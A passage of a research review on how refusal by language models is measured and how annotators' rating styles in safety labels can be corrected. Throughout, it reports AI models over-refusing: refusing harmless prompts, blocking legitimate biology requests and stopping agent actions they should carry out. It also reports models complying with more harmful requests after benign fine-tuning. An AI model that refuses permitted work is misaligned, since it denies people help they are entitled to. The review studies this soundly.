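People sometimes disagree about whether an answer counts as a refusal. Three researchers labeled a model's answers to XSTest for *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), and each pair agreed on 90% to 95% of the answers. They disagreed when the model asked for clarification, gave partial help or corrected a mistake in the question. An automatic classifier matched the researchers' majority label on 89.5% of answers.

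Searching for phrases such as "I can't help" is a less reliable way to measure refusal than having a judge assess the answers. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that phrase searching put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, compared with 20.9% under the judge, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered anyway. For Claude Opus 5, phrase searching gave a lower rate than the judge (7.0% compared with 11.5%) because that model refused in more conversational language. The prompts were a mixture of harmless, harmful and controversial requests.

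Some refusals come from a separate filter rather than the main model. On OR-Bench-Hard, a difficult set of harmless prompts, a filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. Nearly three quarters of the apparent over-refusal therefore came from the filter. If annotators' response styles had affected the filter's training data, retraining the main model would leave most of these refusals in place.

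An answer can be safe without being a refusal. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that models complied with requests more often than they gave harmful answers. Neither a low nor a high refusal rate guarantees safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out that a model that refuses most requests may still give dangerous answers to the rest.

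In comparisons between languages, researchers can also mistake poor language ability for refusal. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 models with harmful requests adapted to 10 countries and counted irrelevant or incoherent replies separately from refusals. Among 27 models developed for local markets, those that gave fewer unsafe answers tended to give more of these replies (a correlation of −0.81). If researchers counted every failure to help as a refusal, a model with poor Hindi might appear to have learned caution from Indian annotators.

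### Separating caution from good judgment

A model can refuse more harmful requests because it has become better at recognizing them or because it now refuses more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate these possibilities with two measures from signal detection theory. If *H* is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and *F* is the share of harmless ones, then:

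*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. A higher *d′* means the model better distinguishes the two kinds of request. A lower *c* means it refuses more readily.

| Hypothetical model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90.0% | 10.0% | 2.6 | 0 |
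| B | 96.3% | 21.7% | 2.6 | −0.5 |
| C | 96.3% | 3.7% | 3.6 | 0 |

Models B and C refuse the same share of harmful requests, but C is better than A at recognizing them, while B just refuses more readily.

These measures are useful for studying annotators because different distortions should affect them differently. In the earlier example of a reward model with distorted scores, halving the differences between answers lowers *d′* from 3.7 to 2.8 and leaves *c* at 0. Scoring every refusal too high lowers *c* from 0 to −0.66 but barely changes *d′*, from 3.7 to 3.6. A style that compresses ratings should therefore make a model worse at telling requests apart, and a bias toward refusals should make it more cautious.

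### How often current models over-refuse

Several tests from 2026 found high rates of over-refusal, although they measured quite different things.

| Test | Harmless task | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench-Hard | Requests that seem harmful | 23.6% for Claude Opus 5, including its filter |
| RefusalBench | Legitimate biology research | 57.9% for GPT-5.5 |
| SteerBench-Work | Actions that an AI agent should carry out | 28.1% across 30 model configurations |

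The cases in these tests were chosen because models were likely to get them wrong, so the rates don't show how often ordinary users meet a refusal. Recent models make few mistakes on the older, classic sets of over-refusal prompts, which *Door-in-the-Face Requests* describes as nearly saturated. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) found that agents wrongly went ahead in only 1.0% of the cases where they should have stopped, so their errors were overwhelmingly on the cautious side.

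In *RefusalBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of clearly legitimate biology requests but only 51.9% of borderline ones. Caution alone cannot explain this, because a model that had learned to be too strict should refuse borderline requests at least as often as legitimate ones. The difference came from four areas of biology that involve design work, which suggests that refusals depended more on the subject of a request than on its risk.

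The refusal rate in this test also depends on how refusal is defined. Across all prompts, models refused outright or indirectly 30.2% of the time. The rate rises to 47.3% if partial answers and failures to respond are counted as refusals.

### Known causes of over-refusal

According to *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), the XSTest paper attributed over-refusal to models' sensitivity to certain words, which it called lexical overfitting. Training data can strengthen this sensitivity even when every label is correct.

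Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained models on 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary instructions. The safety examples paired harmful requests with refusals, most of which opened with a stock phrase such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then gave a reason. They trained some models on the full refusals and others on the reasons alone.

| Llama-3.1-8B trained on | Answers harmless XSTest prompts | Complies with harmful AdvBench prompts |
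|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase and reason | 39% | 2% |
| Stock phrase only | 48% | 3% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% |
| Reason that names the specific danger | 80% | 4% |

Removing the stock phrase raised the model's answer rate on harmless prompts by 32 percentage points. The requests and the decisions to refuse them were the same in each version, so differences between annotators could not have caused the change. However, compliance with a second set of harmful prompts rose slightly, from 2% to 6%.

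Annotators whose harm ratings change with a request's wording, like some of those in PluriHarms, could teach a model the same habit.

The mix of training data also affects refusals, and can make them less frequent. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) gave safety-trained models further training on harmless data. In 84 of 138 cases, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. The models' internal activity still showed whether a request was harmful, so they had become less likely to refuse without losing the ability to recognize harm.

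A developer's written instructions can make the same model more or less cautious. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models system prompts with different priorities. All 13 refused more readily when the prompt emphasized refusing unsafe requests (average *c* of 0.30) than when it emphasized answering (average *c* of 0.55). If *d′* were 2.4 in both cases, a model with these averages would refuse about 82% instead of 74% of harmful requests, and 7% instead of 4% of harmless ones. More specific instructions also increased refusals, but didn't reliably improve the models' ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

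The newest models in that study, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered only 28 to 30 XSTest requests for each prompt, so one different answer would noticeably change a model's result. The findings are more reliable for the ten open-weight models, which answered 850 requests.

Vague instructions to annotators are another plausible cause. Annotators who don't know what the developer counts as harmful may label anything doubtful as harmful. This would look like annotator severity in the data, but clearer guidelines might remove it without statistical correction. The experiments described here did not vary annotators' instructions, so they can't show how much this caution contributes.

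### How much room remains for response styles

Response styles are unlikely to be the main cause of over-refusal, since stock phrases and system prompts can change refusal rates substantially while the annotators stay the same. Response styles could still have a smaller effect. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's analysis, the choice of model affected both *d′* and *c* far more than the choice of system prompt did. Models differ in their annotators, size, training data and safety policies, and nobody has separated the effects of these factors.

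Some of the known causes may also depend on annotators' ratings. If severe annotators put borderline prompts in the harmful set, a researcher who looked only at the finished dataset might blame its composition and overlook the rating habits that produced it.

The gender result from Ali and colleagues gives a very rough idea of how much national response styles might affect refusal. A rating difference that was clearly detectable among about 1,000 people changed the trained models' toxicity by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. If national response styles changed labels as much, and if refusal responded as toxicity did, the effect might be a few percentage points. Both assumptions are uncertain. That would be much smaller than the 32-point effect of stock phrases, but it could still matter in a system that receives millions of borderline requests.

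### The missing experiment

A convincing test would start by having annotators in several countries rate the same material under the same guidelines, pay and time limits. The countries should include some with large annotation workforces, such as India, Kenya and the Philippines. For each prompt, annotators would rate both a refusal and a helpful answer. The prompts would range from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with many borderline cases.

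The same people would also rate unrelated material, such as the clarity of recipes, and judge some answers against both "this response is harmful" and "this response is harmless". Researchers could use these extra ratings to estimate each person's response style without assuming that every difference in harm ratings is an error.

They would then create several versions of the training labels:

| Training labels | What they would show |
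|---|---|
| Each country's original ratings | The total effect of changing the workforce |
| The same ratings, corrected for response style | How much of that effect remains after correction |
| Ratings from annotators randomly reassigned to countries | How large a difference can arise by chance |
| One country's ratings, altered to imitate another's style | The effect of style with judgments held constant |

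Researchers could start with the altered ratings, because they could produce them from an existing dataset without paying for new ones. They could apply a stronger extreme style to one set of ratings and a stronger midpoint style to another, then train a model on each. Any consistent difference in refusals would have to come from the alteration. Such a difference would show that a response style can affect refusals, but only the comparison between real workforces could show whether national differences are large enough to have that effect.

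Every model should have the same starting point, number of examples and training settings. The starting model should refuse some requests but not nearly all of them, so that the refusal rate can rise or fall. A control model trained only on neutral data is also necessary, since further training can weaken refusals even when the data are harmless.

Each version of the labels would need several training runs, because chance affects the results. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety* found differences in harmfulness among five models with similar fine-tuning. If over-refusal varied between such runs with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, researchers would need about 28 runs per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference.

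Pairing the runs would reduce this number. In each pair, both models would start from the same weights and see the examples in the same order, so much of the random variation would cancel out. If results within pairs had a correlation of 0.75, fewer than 10 pairs would be enough. Kim and Choi used such pairs because changes unrelated to the judge's preference were often larger than the effect they wanted to measure.

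The researchers should also compare training methods. If response style causes the difference in refusal, the difference should be largest when models are trained on safe/unsafe labels made from individual ratings, and close to zero when they are trained on the same annotators' direct choices between a refusal and a helpful answer. An equally large difference under both methods would suggest that the annotators really disagree about when to refuse.

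Finally, the models would answer new harmful and harmless prompts without any external filter. People who don't know which labels each model was trained on would check a sample of the answers, with separate categories for refusals, partial help and incoherent replies. The researchers could then report *d′* and *c* for each model.

If models trained on different countries' original ratings differed, but models trained on the corrected ratings did not, response style would be the likely cause. If the difference remained, the countries might disagree about harm, or the correction might be inadequate. The altered ratings would help distinguish these explanations, because the researchers would know exactly which style they had added and could check whether the correction removed it.

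## Corrections that rescale each annotator's ratings

A developer who suspects that annotators use a scale differently can rescale each person's ratings before training on them. The calculation is simple and needs only a record of who gave which rating. Rescaling can remove a response style, but it can also remove real differences in harm, and the developer can't tell which has happened from the ratings alone.

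### Centering, standardizing and ranking

In the formulas below, *x* is a rating, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of all the ratings by the same annotator.

centered rating = *x* − *m*

standardized rating = (*x* − *m*) / *s*

rank = 1 + number of items rated lower + ½ × number of other items rated the same

Centering removes an annotator's offset, and standardizing also removes the slope. Ranking keeps only the order of the items, so it also removes the uneven stretching caused by an extreme response style.

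Suppose annotator A, who favors the ends of a 0–4 harm scale, and annotator B, who avoids them, rate the same four responses.

| | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 1, 3, 3, 1 |
| Centered | −2, 2, 2, −2 | −1, 1, 1, −1 |
| Standardized | −1, 1, 1, −1 | −1, 1, 1, −1 |
| Ranked | 1.5, 3.5, 3.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 3.5, 3.5, 1.5 |

Both sets of ratings average 2, but their standard deviations are 2 and 1. Dividing by the standard deviation makes them identical.

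This is an improvement only if A and B saw the same harm. A may instead have recognized clear cases that B was unsure about. Fontaine, Sekwena and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests*, expected people with more emotional intelligence to choose endpoints more often, because many answers in such tests are clearly right or clearly wrong. Standardizing would hide that skill. It can also give an annotator who alternates between 2 and 3 without reading anything the same scores of −1 and 1 as A.

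Converting ratings to ranks discards the size of the gaps between them. Ratings of 0, 1 and 4 and ratings of 0, 3 and 4 both become ranks 1, 2 and 3, although the middle response is almost harmless in the first set and almost the worst possible in the second.

### When rescaling hides the harm

All three methods compare an annotator's ratings only with that person's other ratings. They fail when annotators receive different material.

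Suppose annotator C receives four dangerous responses and rates them 4, 4, 3 and 4. The average is 3.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the standardized ratings are 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 and 0.58. Annotator D receives four nearly harmless responses and rates them 1, 1, 0 and 1. D's standardized ratings are the same as C's. Centering and ranking don't help, because they also give C and D identical results.

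The corrected data no longer show that C's responses were harmful. The response that C rated 3 now has a score of −1.73, lower than the −1 of the responses that A rated 0. If the developer treats every positive score as unsafe, three of D's nearly harmless responses are labeled unsafe and one of C's dangerous responses is labeled safe. A model trained on such labels could learn to refuse harmless requests and comply with harmful ones, even though neither annotator had an unusual response style.

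Fischer and Milfont (2010), in *Standardization in psychological research*, illustrate the problem by comparing a mouse with an elephant. Standardizing body-part lengths within each animal could lead to the conclusion that the mouse has the longer tail, because its tail is long relative to the rest of its body.

Centering can also create false correlations. If annotators rate five qualities of each response, such as harmfulness and clarity, and the developer subtracts each person's average across the five, the correlations between the qualities will average −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, however the qualities are really related. This assumes that the centered ratings vary equally for all five qualities.

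Random assignment reduces the main problem because it gives each annotator items with about the same average harm, provided each annotator rates more than a few items. If the harm of individual responses has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the average harm of four random responses has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and the average for 100 responses has a standard deviation of 0.12 points.

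Another remedy is to calculate each person's usual rating from unrelated material. *Controlling for Culture-Specific Response Styles in the VOC Study* describes this approach for surveys, using randomly selected questions on unrelated subjects. In safety work, the developer could subtract an annotator's average rating for the clarity of recipes instead of their average harm rating. The same paper cites a guideline that within-person rescaling suits questionnaires that measure more than 10 different things with correlations below 0.30, whereas a set of harm ratings measures only one thing.

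### The debate among survey researchers

Survey researchers call within-person rescaling ipsatization. Much of their debate about it concerns surveys of values, in which people rate how important goals such as security, tradition and pleasure are to them. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who developed the most widely used theory of values, favors centering each person's ratings on their own average because behavior depends on which values a person puts ahead of others.

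In *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, Borg and Bardi (2016) compared original and centered ratings using survey answers from 54,673 adults in 29 European countries. They correlated the value ratings with eight other answers, on topics such as health, optimism and religion. For each of the eight, the strongest correlation came from the original ratings. For example, valuing self-direction correlated with having a sense of direction in life at 0.23 before centering and 0.11 after.

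The average that centering removes correlated at 0.22 with the same answer. Borg and Bardi conclude that the average can be informative, since some people may be guided by values more than others. But people also used rating scales to answer the questions about their lives, so a habit of choosing high numbers could have produced some of the correlation. The average was a weaker predictor of how often people attended religious services (0.07) or met friends (0.09), which fits either explanation.

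The same paper cites an earlier study with the opposite result. In that study, personality ratings from people with little formal education showed the expected five traits clearly only after correction for each person's average rating.

Simulations can help with this disagreement because the researcher knows the true scores. Rudnev (2021), in *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*, found that centering made scores more accurate when a common influence such as a response style affected all the answers, except when the values themselves were consistently and positively correlated. Harm ratings may often be correlated in this way, because an annotator who really sees more harm in one response may see more in the others too. Rudnev concludes that both centering and not centering can cause bias, and gives no general recommendation.

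Few corrections have clearly improved comparisons across countries. He, Van De Vijver and colleagues (2017), in *On enhancing the cross-cultural comparability of Likert-Scale Personality and Value Measures*, tried several on data from university students in 16 countries. Ipsatization made answers to questions about the same trait less consistent and made the countries harder to compare. Correcting for directly measured response styles left comparability unchanged, but it was the only method that seemed to make countries' average conscientiousness fit outside evidence better.

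Fischer and Milfont found that rescaling could distort results even within one group. They standardized 150 students' answers to a personality questionnaire and could adequately recover only two of its five traits.

The choice of correction can also change the conclusion. *An Examination of Different Scale Usage Correction Procedures* (He, Chung and Van De Vijver, 2020) compared corrections using PISA data from 64 countries. Average scores and the relationships between variables differed by correction, and the corrections had the least effect on students with higher mathematics scores and on girls who had not repeated a grade. In *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024) reanalyzed a published link between economic development and experiences of love in 45 countries. When they adjusted for extreme style, the link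 shrank by about half and was no longer clearly different from zero. They recommend trying several corrections, since none is evidently the best.

A recent study is closer to annotation because people rated an AI model's output instead of themselves. Spanio, Zampini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste—sound correspondences in AI-generated music*, had 361 people in Argentina, Italy and Japan rate how sweet, bitter, happy or sad short pieces of music seemed. Each person gave 36 ratings from 1 to 5. Japanese participants averaged 2.69, compared with 1.98 in Argentina and 1.97 in Italy, but chose 1 or 5 about half as often as the others.

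The researchers standardized each person's ratings, which set everyone's average to zero and so removed the difference between the countries' averages. They attribute most of the original difference to scale use. A midpoint style is a plausible cause, since pulling ratings toward 3 would raise averages that were below 3. But the difference would also have disappeared if Japanese participants had really heard more in the music.

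The differences that remained after standardizing are more informative. Rough, dissonant pieces usually seemed sour to Italian and Japanese participants but bitter to Argentine ones, and standardizing barely changed the size of such effects. Standardized harm ratings could likewise still show that annotators in one country find religious insults worse than violent threats while those in another find the reverse, but not that annotators in one country find everything more harmful.

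### Pulling uncertain estimates toward the average

An annotator's average and standard deviation can be far off when calculated from only a few ratings. To address this, empirical-Bayes shrinkage combines each annotator's estimate with the average for all annotators, giving more weight to the annotator's own ratings when there are more of them. Raj applies this method to reward models in PEBS (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage).

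The method starts with a reward model trained on everyone's feedback. For each annotator, it then fits a straight line between the reward model's scores and that person's ratings:

rating = slope × reward model's score + offset + noise

This avoids much of the problem with annotators C and D. If the reward model predicts high ratings for the dangerous responses C rated, C's offset is close to zero. Standardizing does not compare C's ratings with a prediction. However, the reward model's scores are a poor reference if it has learned one group's rating habits as though they were differences in harm.

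PEBS next pulls each offset and slope toward the population value:

corrected estimate = ω × annotator's own estimate + (1 − ω) × population value

ω = τ² / (τ² + *V*)

Here τ² is the variance of the true values among annotators, and *V* is the error variance of one annotator's estimate. The method calculates τ² by subtracting the average error variance from the variance of the annotators' estimates. For example, if estimated slopes have a variance of 0.10 and the average error variance is 0.06, τ² is 0.04.

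With τ² = 0.04, an annotator whose slope has an error variance of 0.01 gets a weight of 0.04/0.05, or 0.8. If the annotator's own slope is 1.5 and the population's is 1, the corrected slope is 1.4. An annotator with the same slope but an error variance of 0.16 gets a weight of 0.04/0.20, or 0.2, and a corrected slope of 1.1. Error variance is inversely proportional to the number of ratings, so the first annotator could have given 80 ratings and the second 5.

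Raj uses the fitted line to predict how a particular person would rate a response. To correct labels, a developer would run the calculation backward:

corrected rating = (rating − offset) / slope

In the earlier example, two annotators rated responses out of 100. One, with an offset of 15, rated a refusal worth 50 at 65. The other, with a slope of 0.5 and an offset of 25, rated a helpful answer worth 70 at 60. The table shows what happens if the population has a slope of 1 and an offset of 0.

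| Weight on the annotator's own estimates | Refusal | Helpful answer | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 65 | 60 | Refusal |
| 0.2 | 62 | 61 | Refusal |
| 0.8 | 53 | 67 | Helpful answer |
| 1 | 50 | 70 | Helpful answer |

With few ratings per annotator, shrinkage may therefore correct too little to fix the order. A weight of 1 for everyone would fix it here because the example assumes perfect estimates. With real data, that weight would also include each person's random errors in the correction.

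### How well PEBS works

Raj tested how closely four methods could predict held-out PRISM ratings, using root mean squared error, which counts large misses more heavily than small ones.

| Method | Error, in points out of 100 | Compared with one line for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's scores, unadjusted | 27.13 | 6.3% higher |
| One offset and slope for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| A separate offset and slope for each person | 23.73 | 7.02% lower |
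| Separate values with shrinkage (PEBS) | 23.33 | 8.58% lower |

The improvement is consistent but modest, since a typical prediction is still off by more than 20 points. Correcting only offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, while correcting only slopes reduced it by 0.74%. The gain from offsets appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores, so most of the benefit comes from knowing how high a person usually rates.

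In harder tests, the improvement fell to 7.55% when the method predicted later ratings from earlier ones, and to 5.88% when it predicted ratings in a conversation it had not used. In the latter test, a method that learns typical kinds of users reduced the error by 8.13%, but it needs extra computation for each prediction.

PEBS reduced the error in predicting harm ratings by 9.66% on PluriHarms, a result more relevant to safety. Everyone in PluriHarms rated the same prompts, so offsets can't reflect differences in what people chose to discuss, as they might in PRISM. Predictions on this dataset improved only when Raj corrected both offsets and slopes, and correcting either alone made them worse.

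Lower error in these tests means the predictions came closer to the ratings each annotator would give. It doesn't show that removing the offsets and slopes would bring ratings closer to the true harm.

Shrinkage greatly reduces the number of ratings that a developer needs from each annotator. With about five or more ratings per person, PEBS beat the single line shared by all annotators, whereas separate lines without shrinkage needed about 20 to match the single line. With around three ratings, PEBS did worse than the single line, so Raj advises using PEBS only once an annotator has at least five.

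Rescaling each person's scores doesn't change which response the reward model ranks first, but Raj improved accuracy on the PRISM comparisons by relabeling them with corrected rewards and training new models on them. On comparisons from people outside the training data, accuracy rose by 8.81 percentage points for a Llama model and 12.90 points for a Mistral model. The Mistral result is more reliable because it averages seven training runs, while the Llama result comes from one. Some of the gain may come from relabeling itself, which can replace people's inconsistent choices with more consistent ones.

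Raj also trained a model by reinforcement learning with and without the correction. Training with the uncorrected reward broke down once the model had moved far enough from its starting point, but training with the corrected reward remained stable. Both experiments suggest that annotators' rating habits can affect a trained model, though neither measured refusals.

### Where PEBS failed

In one test with four base models, PEBS increased prediction error by 171% with Llama-3-8B and 110% with Yi-1.5-34B, but reduced it by 42% with Phi-3-medium-14B. The result for Mistral-Small-22B was too uncertain to interpret.

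The HelpSteer2 dataset doesn't identify which annotator gave which rating, so for this test Raj treated its five rated qualities, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five raters. The test therefore did not involve differences between people. The failures occurred when the reward models were trained only on coherence ratings. When they were trained on verbosity ratings instead, PEBS reduced the error in coherence by 42% to 43% with all four base models.

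The two failing models used only one or two scores for nearly all responses. A slope is hard to estimate when the scores barely vary, which may explain the failures, though Raj treats the pattern as a warning sign and not an established cause. Results were more stable with real annotators, where PEBS reduced the error on both PRISM and PluriHarms with each of three reward models, including a smaller Llama model. A developer could still check how much a reward model's scores vary before relying on the correction.

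The other failure matters more for safety labels. On MultiPref, where annotators compare responses on a five-point scale, a formula for estimating the benefit of PEBS predicted an 18% reduction in error, but the actual reduction was 0.47%. On four datasets that fit the method's assumptions better, the prediction was within 0.2 percentage points of the actual reduction.

Raj attributes the difference to those assumptions. PEBS treats ratings as continuous numbers with bell-shaped variation, which is reasonable for a 0–100 scale but much less so for five ordered categories. Many harm scales have only five points, so the PluriHarms result may not hold for them.

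### The cost to annotators with unusual ratings

PEBS improved predictions for 71.9% of the PRISM participants and worsened them for the other 28.1%. The results varied most among people with few ratings, whose estimates PEBS pulls furthest toward the average.

In PRISM, true offsets had a variance of about 116, and individual ratings had a noise variance of about 552. An annotator with six ratings therefore has an error variance of 552/6, or 92, and gets a weight of 0.56. An annotator with 60 ratings gets a weight of 0.93. If both annotators really rate everything 20 points higher than average, PEBS will on average estimate their offsets as 11 and 18.5. Correcting the ratings would leave 9 points of the first annotator's offset in the data and 1.5 points of the second's.

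A remaining error of 9 points may not matter much for one person. But if 50 people from a small group share the habit and have six ratings each, the correction leaves an error of about 9 points in all their ratings. If annotators from underrepresented groups tend to have fewer ratings, the correction will work least well for them. Raj recommends checking such annotators separately when rare, extreme views matter to the decision.

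If the extra 20 points instead reflect a real judgment about harm, the correction removes 11 points of that judgment from the annotator with six ratings and 18.5 points from the one with 60. More data makes this loss larger because it gives stronger evidence that the annotator differs from the rest, without showing why. A group that notices a harm others miss could therefore lose most of its influence on the reward model.

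### Why correcting by country is weaker

Developers could instead apply one correction to everyone from a country. *Identifying differences in the experience of (in)authenticity* did this for four cultural regions, subtracting each region's average across all questions and dividing by its standard deviation. Region explained 9% of the variation in extreme style and 11% in acquiescence, so about 90% of the variation in each was between people from the same region.

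PRISM participants' offsets have a standard deviation of about 10.8 points. If country explained 9% of the variance, subtracting a perfectly estimated offset for each country would reduce the standard deviation only to 10.3 points. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because region had no significant effect in PRISM.

Standardizing within countries also gives every country the same average, which removes any real disagreement between countries about how harmful the material is overall. Fischer and Milfont describe a version that centers the answers to each question separately within a group. Applied to harm ratings, it would remove even a disagreement between countries about a single response.

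A national correction may still be useful when a developer has many annotators with only a few ratings each. Hundreds of people from one country can provide a good estimate of a shared habit even if each has rated only three items. The developer could use shrinkage to pull the estimate for each annotator toward the average for their country instead of the average for everyone. The country average would matter most for new annotators and less as their ratings accumulated.

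## Corrections that model how annotators choose a rating

Rescaling treats ratings as continuous numbers, which may explain why PEBS did so little on a five-point preference scale. Other corrections treat a rating as a choice among a few ordered categories and estimate how each annotator makes that choice. Many of these models come from educational testing, where some examiners grade more strictly than others.

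### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model, which Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish apply to AI evaluation, describes how an annotator chooses between two neighboring ratings:

log(*P*_k / *P*_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

*P*_k is the probability of a rating of *k*, and *P*_(k−1) is the probability of the rating just below it. If the right side is 0, the two ratings are equally likely. If it is 1, the higher rating is about 2.7 times as likely as the lower one. On a harm scale, the terms have these meanings:

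| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The latent harm of the response |
| δ | How much harm the question demands (more for "Does it call for violence?" than for "Is it disrespectful?") |
| ρ | How reluctant the annotator is to give high ratings |
| τ_k | The extra hurdle for choosing *k* over *k* − 1 |

Researchers usually call ρ severity because they developed the model for ratings of quality, where a rater who is reluctant to give high ratings is harsh. On a harm scale, an annotator with a high ρ is lenient, because they report less harm.

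In the standard model, all annotators share the same τ values and can differ only in ρ. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish estimate a separate set of τ values for each annotator, which separates severity from extreme or midpoint style. The next table shows how four invented annotators would rate a response for which θ and δ are both 0.

| Annotator | ρ | τ_1 to τ_4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
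| Neutral | 0 | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 5% | 24% | 40% | 24% | 5% | 2.0 |
| Lenient | 1 | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 26% | 42% | 26% | 6% | Under 1% | 1.1 |
| Midpoint | 0 | −3, −1, 1, 3 | 1% | 21% | 56% | 21% | 1% | 2.0 |
| Extreme | 0 | 0.6, 0.2, −0.2, −0.6 | 28% | 15% | 13% | 15% | 28% | 2.0 |

The neutral, midpoint and extreme annotators' ratings all average 2. If the material they rated were balanced around the middle of the scale, a model with shared thresholds would give all three about the same ρ and would not capture the difference in style.

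Separate thresholds also mean that the same rating can imply different levels of latent harm, depending on who gave it. For a response whose only rating is a 3, the latent harm that makes this rating most likely is 1.2 if it came from the neutral annotator, 2.2 from the lenient one, 2.0 from the midpoint one and 0.4 from the extreme one. When several people have rated a response, the model estimates the latent harm that best explains all their ratings together.

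In one sentence of their paper, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish associate avoiding the ends of the scale with closely spaced thresholds. This contradicts their measure of midpoint style, the standard deviation of the thresholds. The table shows that the measure is right.

The standard deviation can still mislead, because thresholds in this model don't have to increase. Tutz (2020) explains in *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models* that each threshold applies only to the choice between two neighboring ratings. The extreme annotator's thresholds decrease, so one of the endpoints is always the most likely rating. If those thresholds ran from 1.5 down to −1.5, their standard deviation would equal the neutral annotator's, yet 77% of the ratings in the example would be 0s and 4s. A developer should check the order of the thresholds as well as their spread.

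### Results with news summaries and hate speech

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model to 6,312 ratings of news summaries from 15 raters, who scored coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including language models, human writers and a method that copied an article's first three sentences. Among the language models, T5 had the highest average rating, followed by a model trained on human-written summaries and then one trained with human feedback. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above every other source, including the human writers. Harsh raters, including the one who favored the middle of the scale, had scored one of these two models.

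Part of the change did not come from correcting for raters, since a simpler model with no rater terms had already moved one of the human-feedback models up to just below T5. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also had to fit the Rasch model separately for each source, because their data could not support a joint version. Comparing the sources therefore assumes that the zero point means the same thing in every fit, which is doubtful when different raters contributed to each. They describe the results as a proof of concept, and the study had no independent measure of quality to show which ranking was right.

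A larger application comes closer to safety labels. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) built a continuous scale that runs from supportive comments to calls for genocide. They had 11,143 crowdworkers in the United States answer ten questions about 50,070 social media comments, such as whether a comment was insulting or dehumanizing. The model combined the answers into one score per comment and adjusted for each worker's severity, ρ. It used the same thresholds for all workers, so the scores don't correct for extreme or midpoint style.

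Kennedy and colleagues also dispute the usual practice of judging labels by how often annotators agree. The model predicts that two annotators with very different values of ρ will rate the same comment differently, so they argue for judging labels by whether each annotator applies the same standard from one comment to the next.

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) placed nine language models on the same scale as human annotators. All nine had a lower ρ than the median human annotator, meaning they identified signs of hate more readily. In a wider set of 33 models, more capable models tended to have a higher ρ (correlation of 0.52).

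A single value of ρ per model hid differences between questions and between the groups that comments were about. The models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their overall severity predicted, and were generally more reluctant to say that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read the severe questions more literally than people do. All nine models also had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims than their overall severity predicted, and most had a higher one for comments about gay people.

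Even the order of the questions changed some models' severity. When Sachdeva and Boudol put the question about genocide first instead of last, GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers fell by almost half. Only the four least capable of the nine models showed significant shifts of this kind.

The models' thresholds were out of order for the questions on dehumanization, violence and genocide, which suggests that the middle answers were not working as intended. The models' agreement scores did not reveal this problem (the score for violence was 0.758, where 1 is perfect). The standard remedy is to merge neighboring answers until the thresholds are in increasing order, but merging also removes evidence of response style, since a question reduced to yes or no has no midpoint. Sachdeva and Boudol estimated one set of thresholds for all nine models, so their results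 do not show which models favored the ends of the scale.

The standard model also assumes that all raters are equally consistent. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) drops this assumption by giving each rater a slope. It adds terms for a rater's bias toward particular subjects, the influence of the previous subject and gradual changes during a session. In safety work, these terms might detect an annotator who finds a rude joke harmless just after reading a weapons request, or one whose ratings become less discriminating late in a shift. Mignemi and colleagues tested the model on ratings of smells and of clinical performance. Each added term must be estimated from the same ratings, so the model suits annotators with long records better than those with a few dozen labels.

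### Alternatives to the Rasch model

Other models describe the annotator's choice differently. The table shows how many parameters each model estimates per annotator on a five-point scale, and what researchers can learn from them.

| Model | Numbers per annotator | What they can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch, shared thresholds | 1 | Severity |
| Rasch, separate thresholds | 4 | Severity and extreme or midpoint style |
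| Ordered regression, separate thresholds | 4 | Severity and extreme or midpoint style |
| Response tree | 3 | Use of the midpoint, direction and use of the ends |
| Dawid–Skene | 20 | Any stable pattern of errors |
| Bradley–Terry with annotator terms | 2 | A lean toward one kind of answer, and decisiveness |

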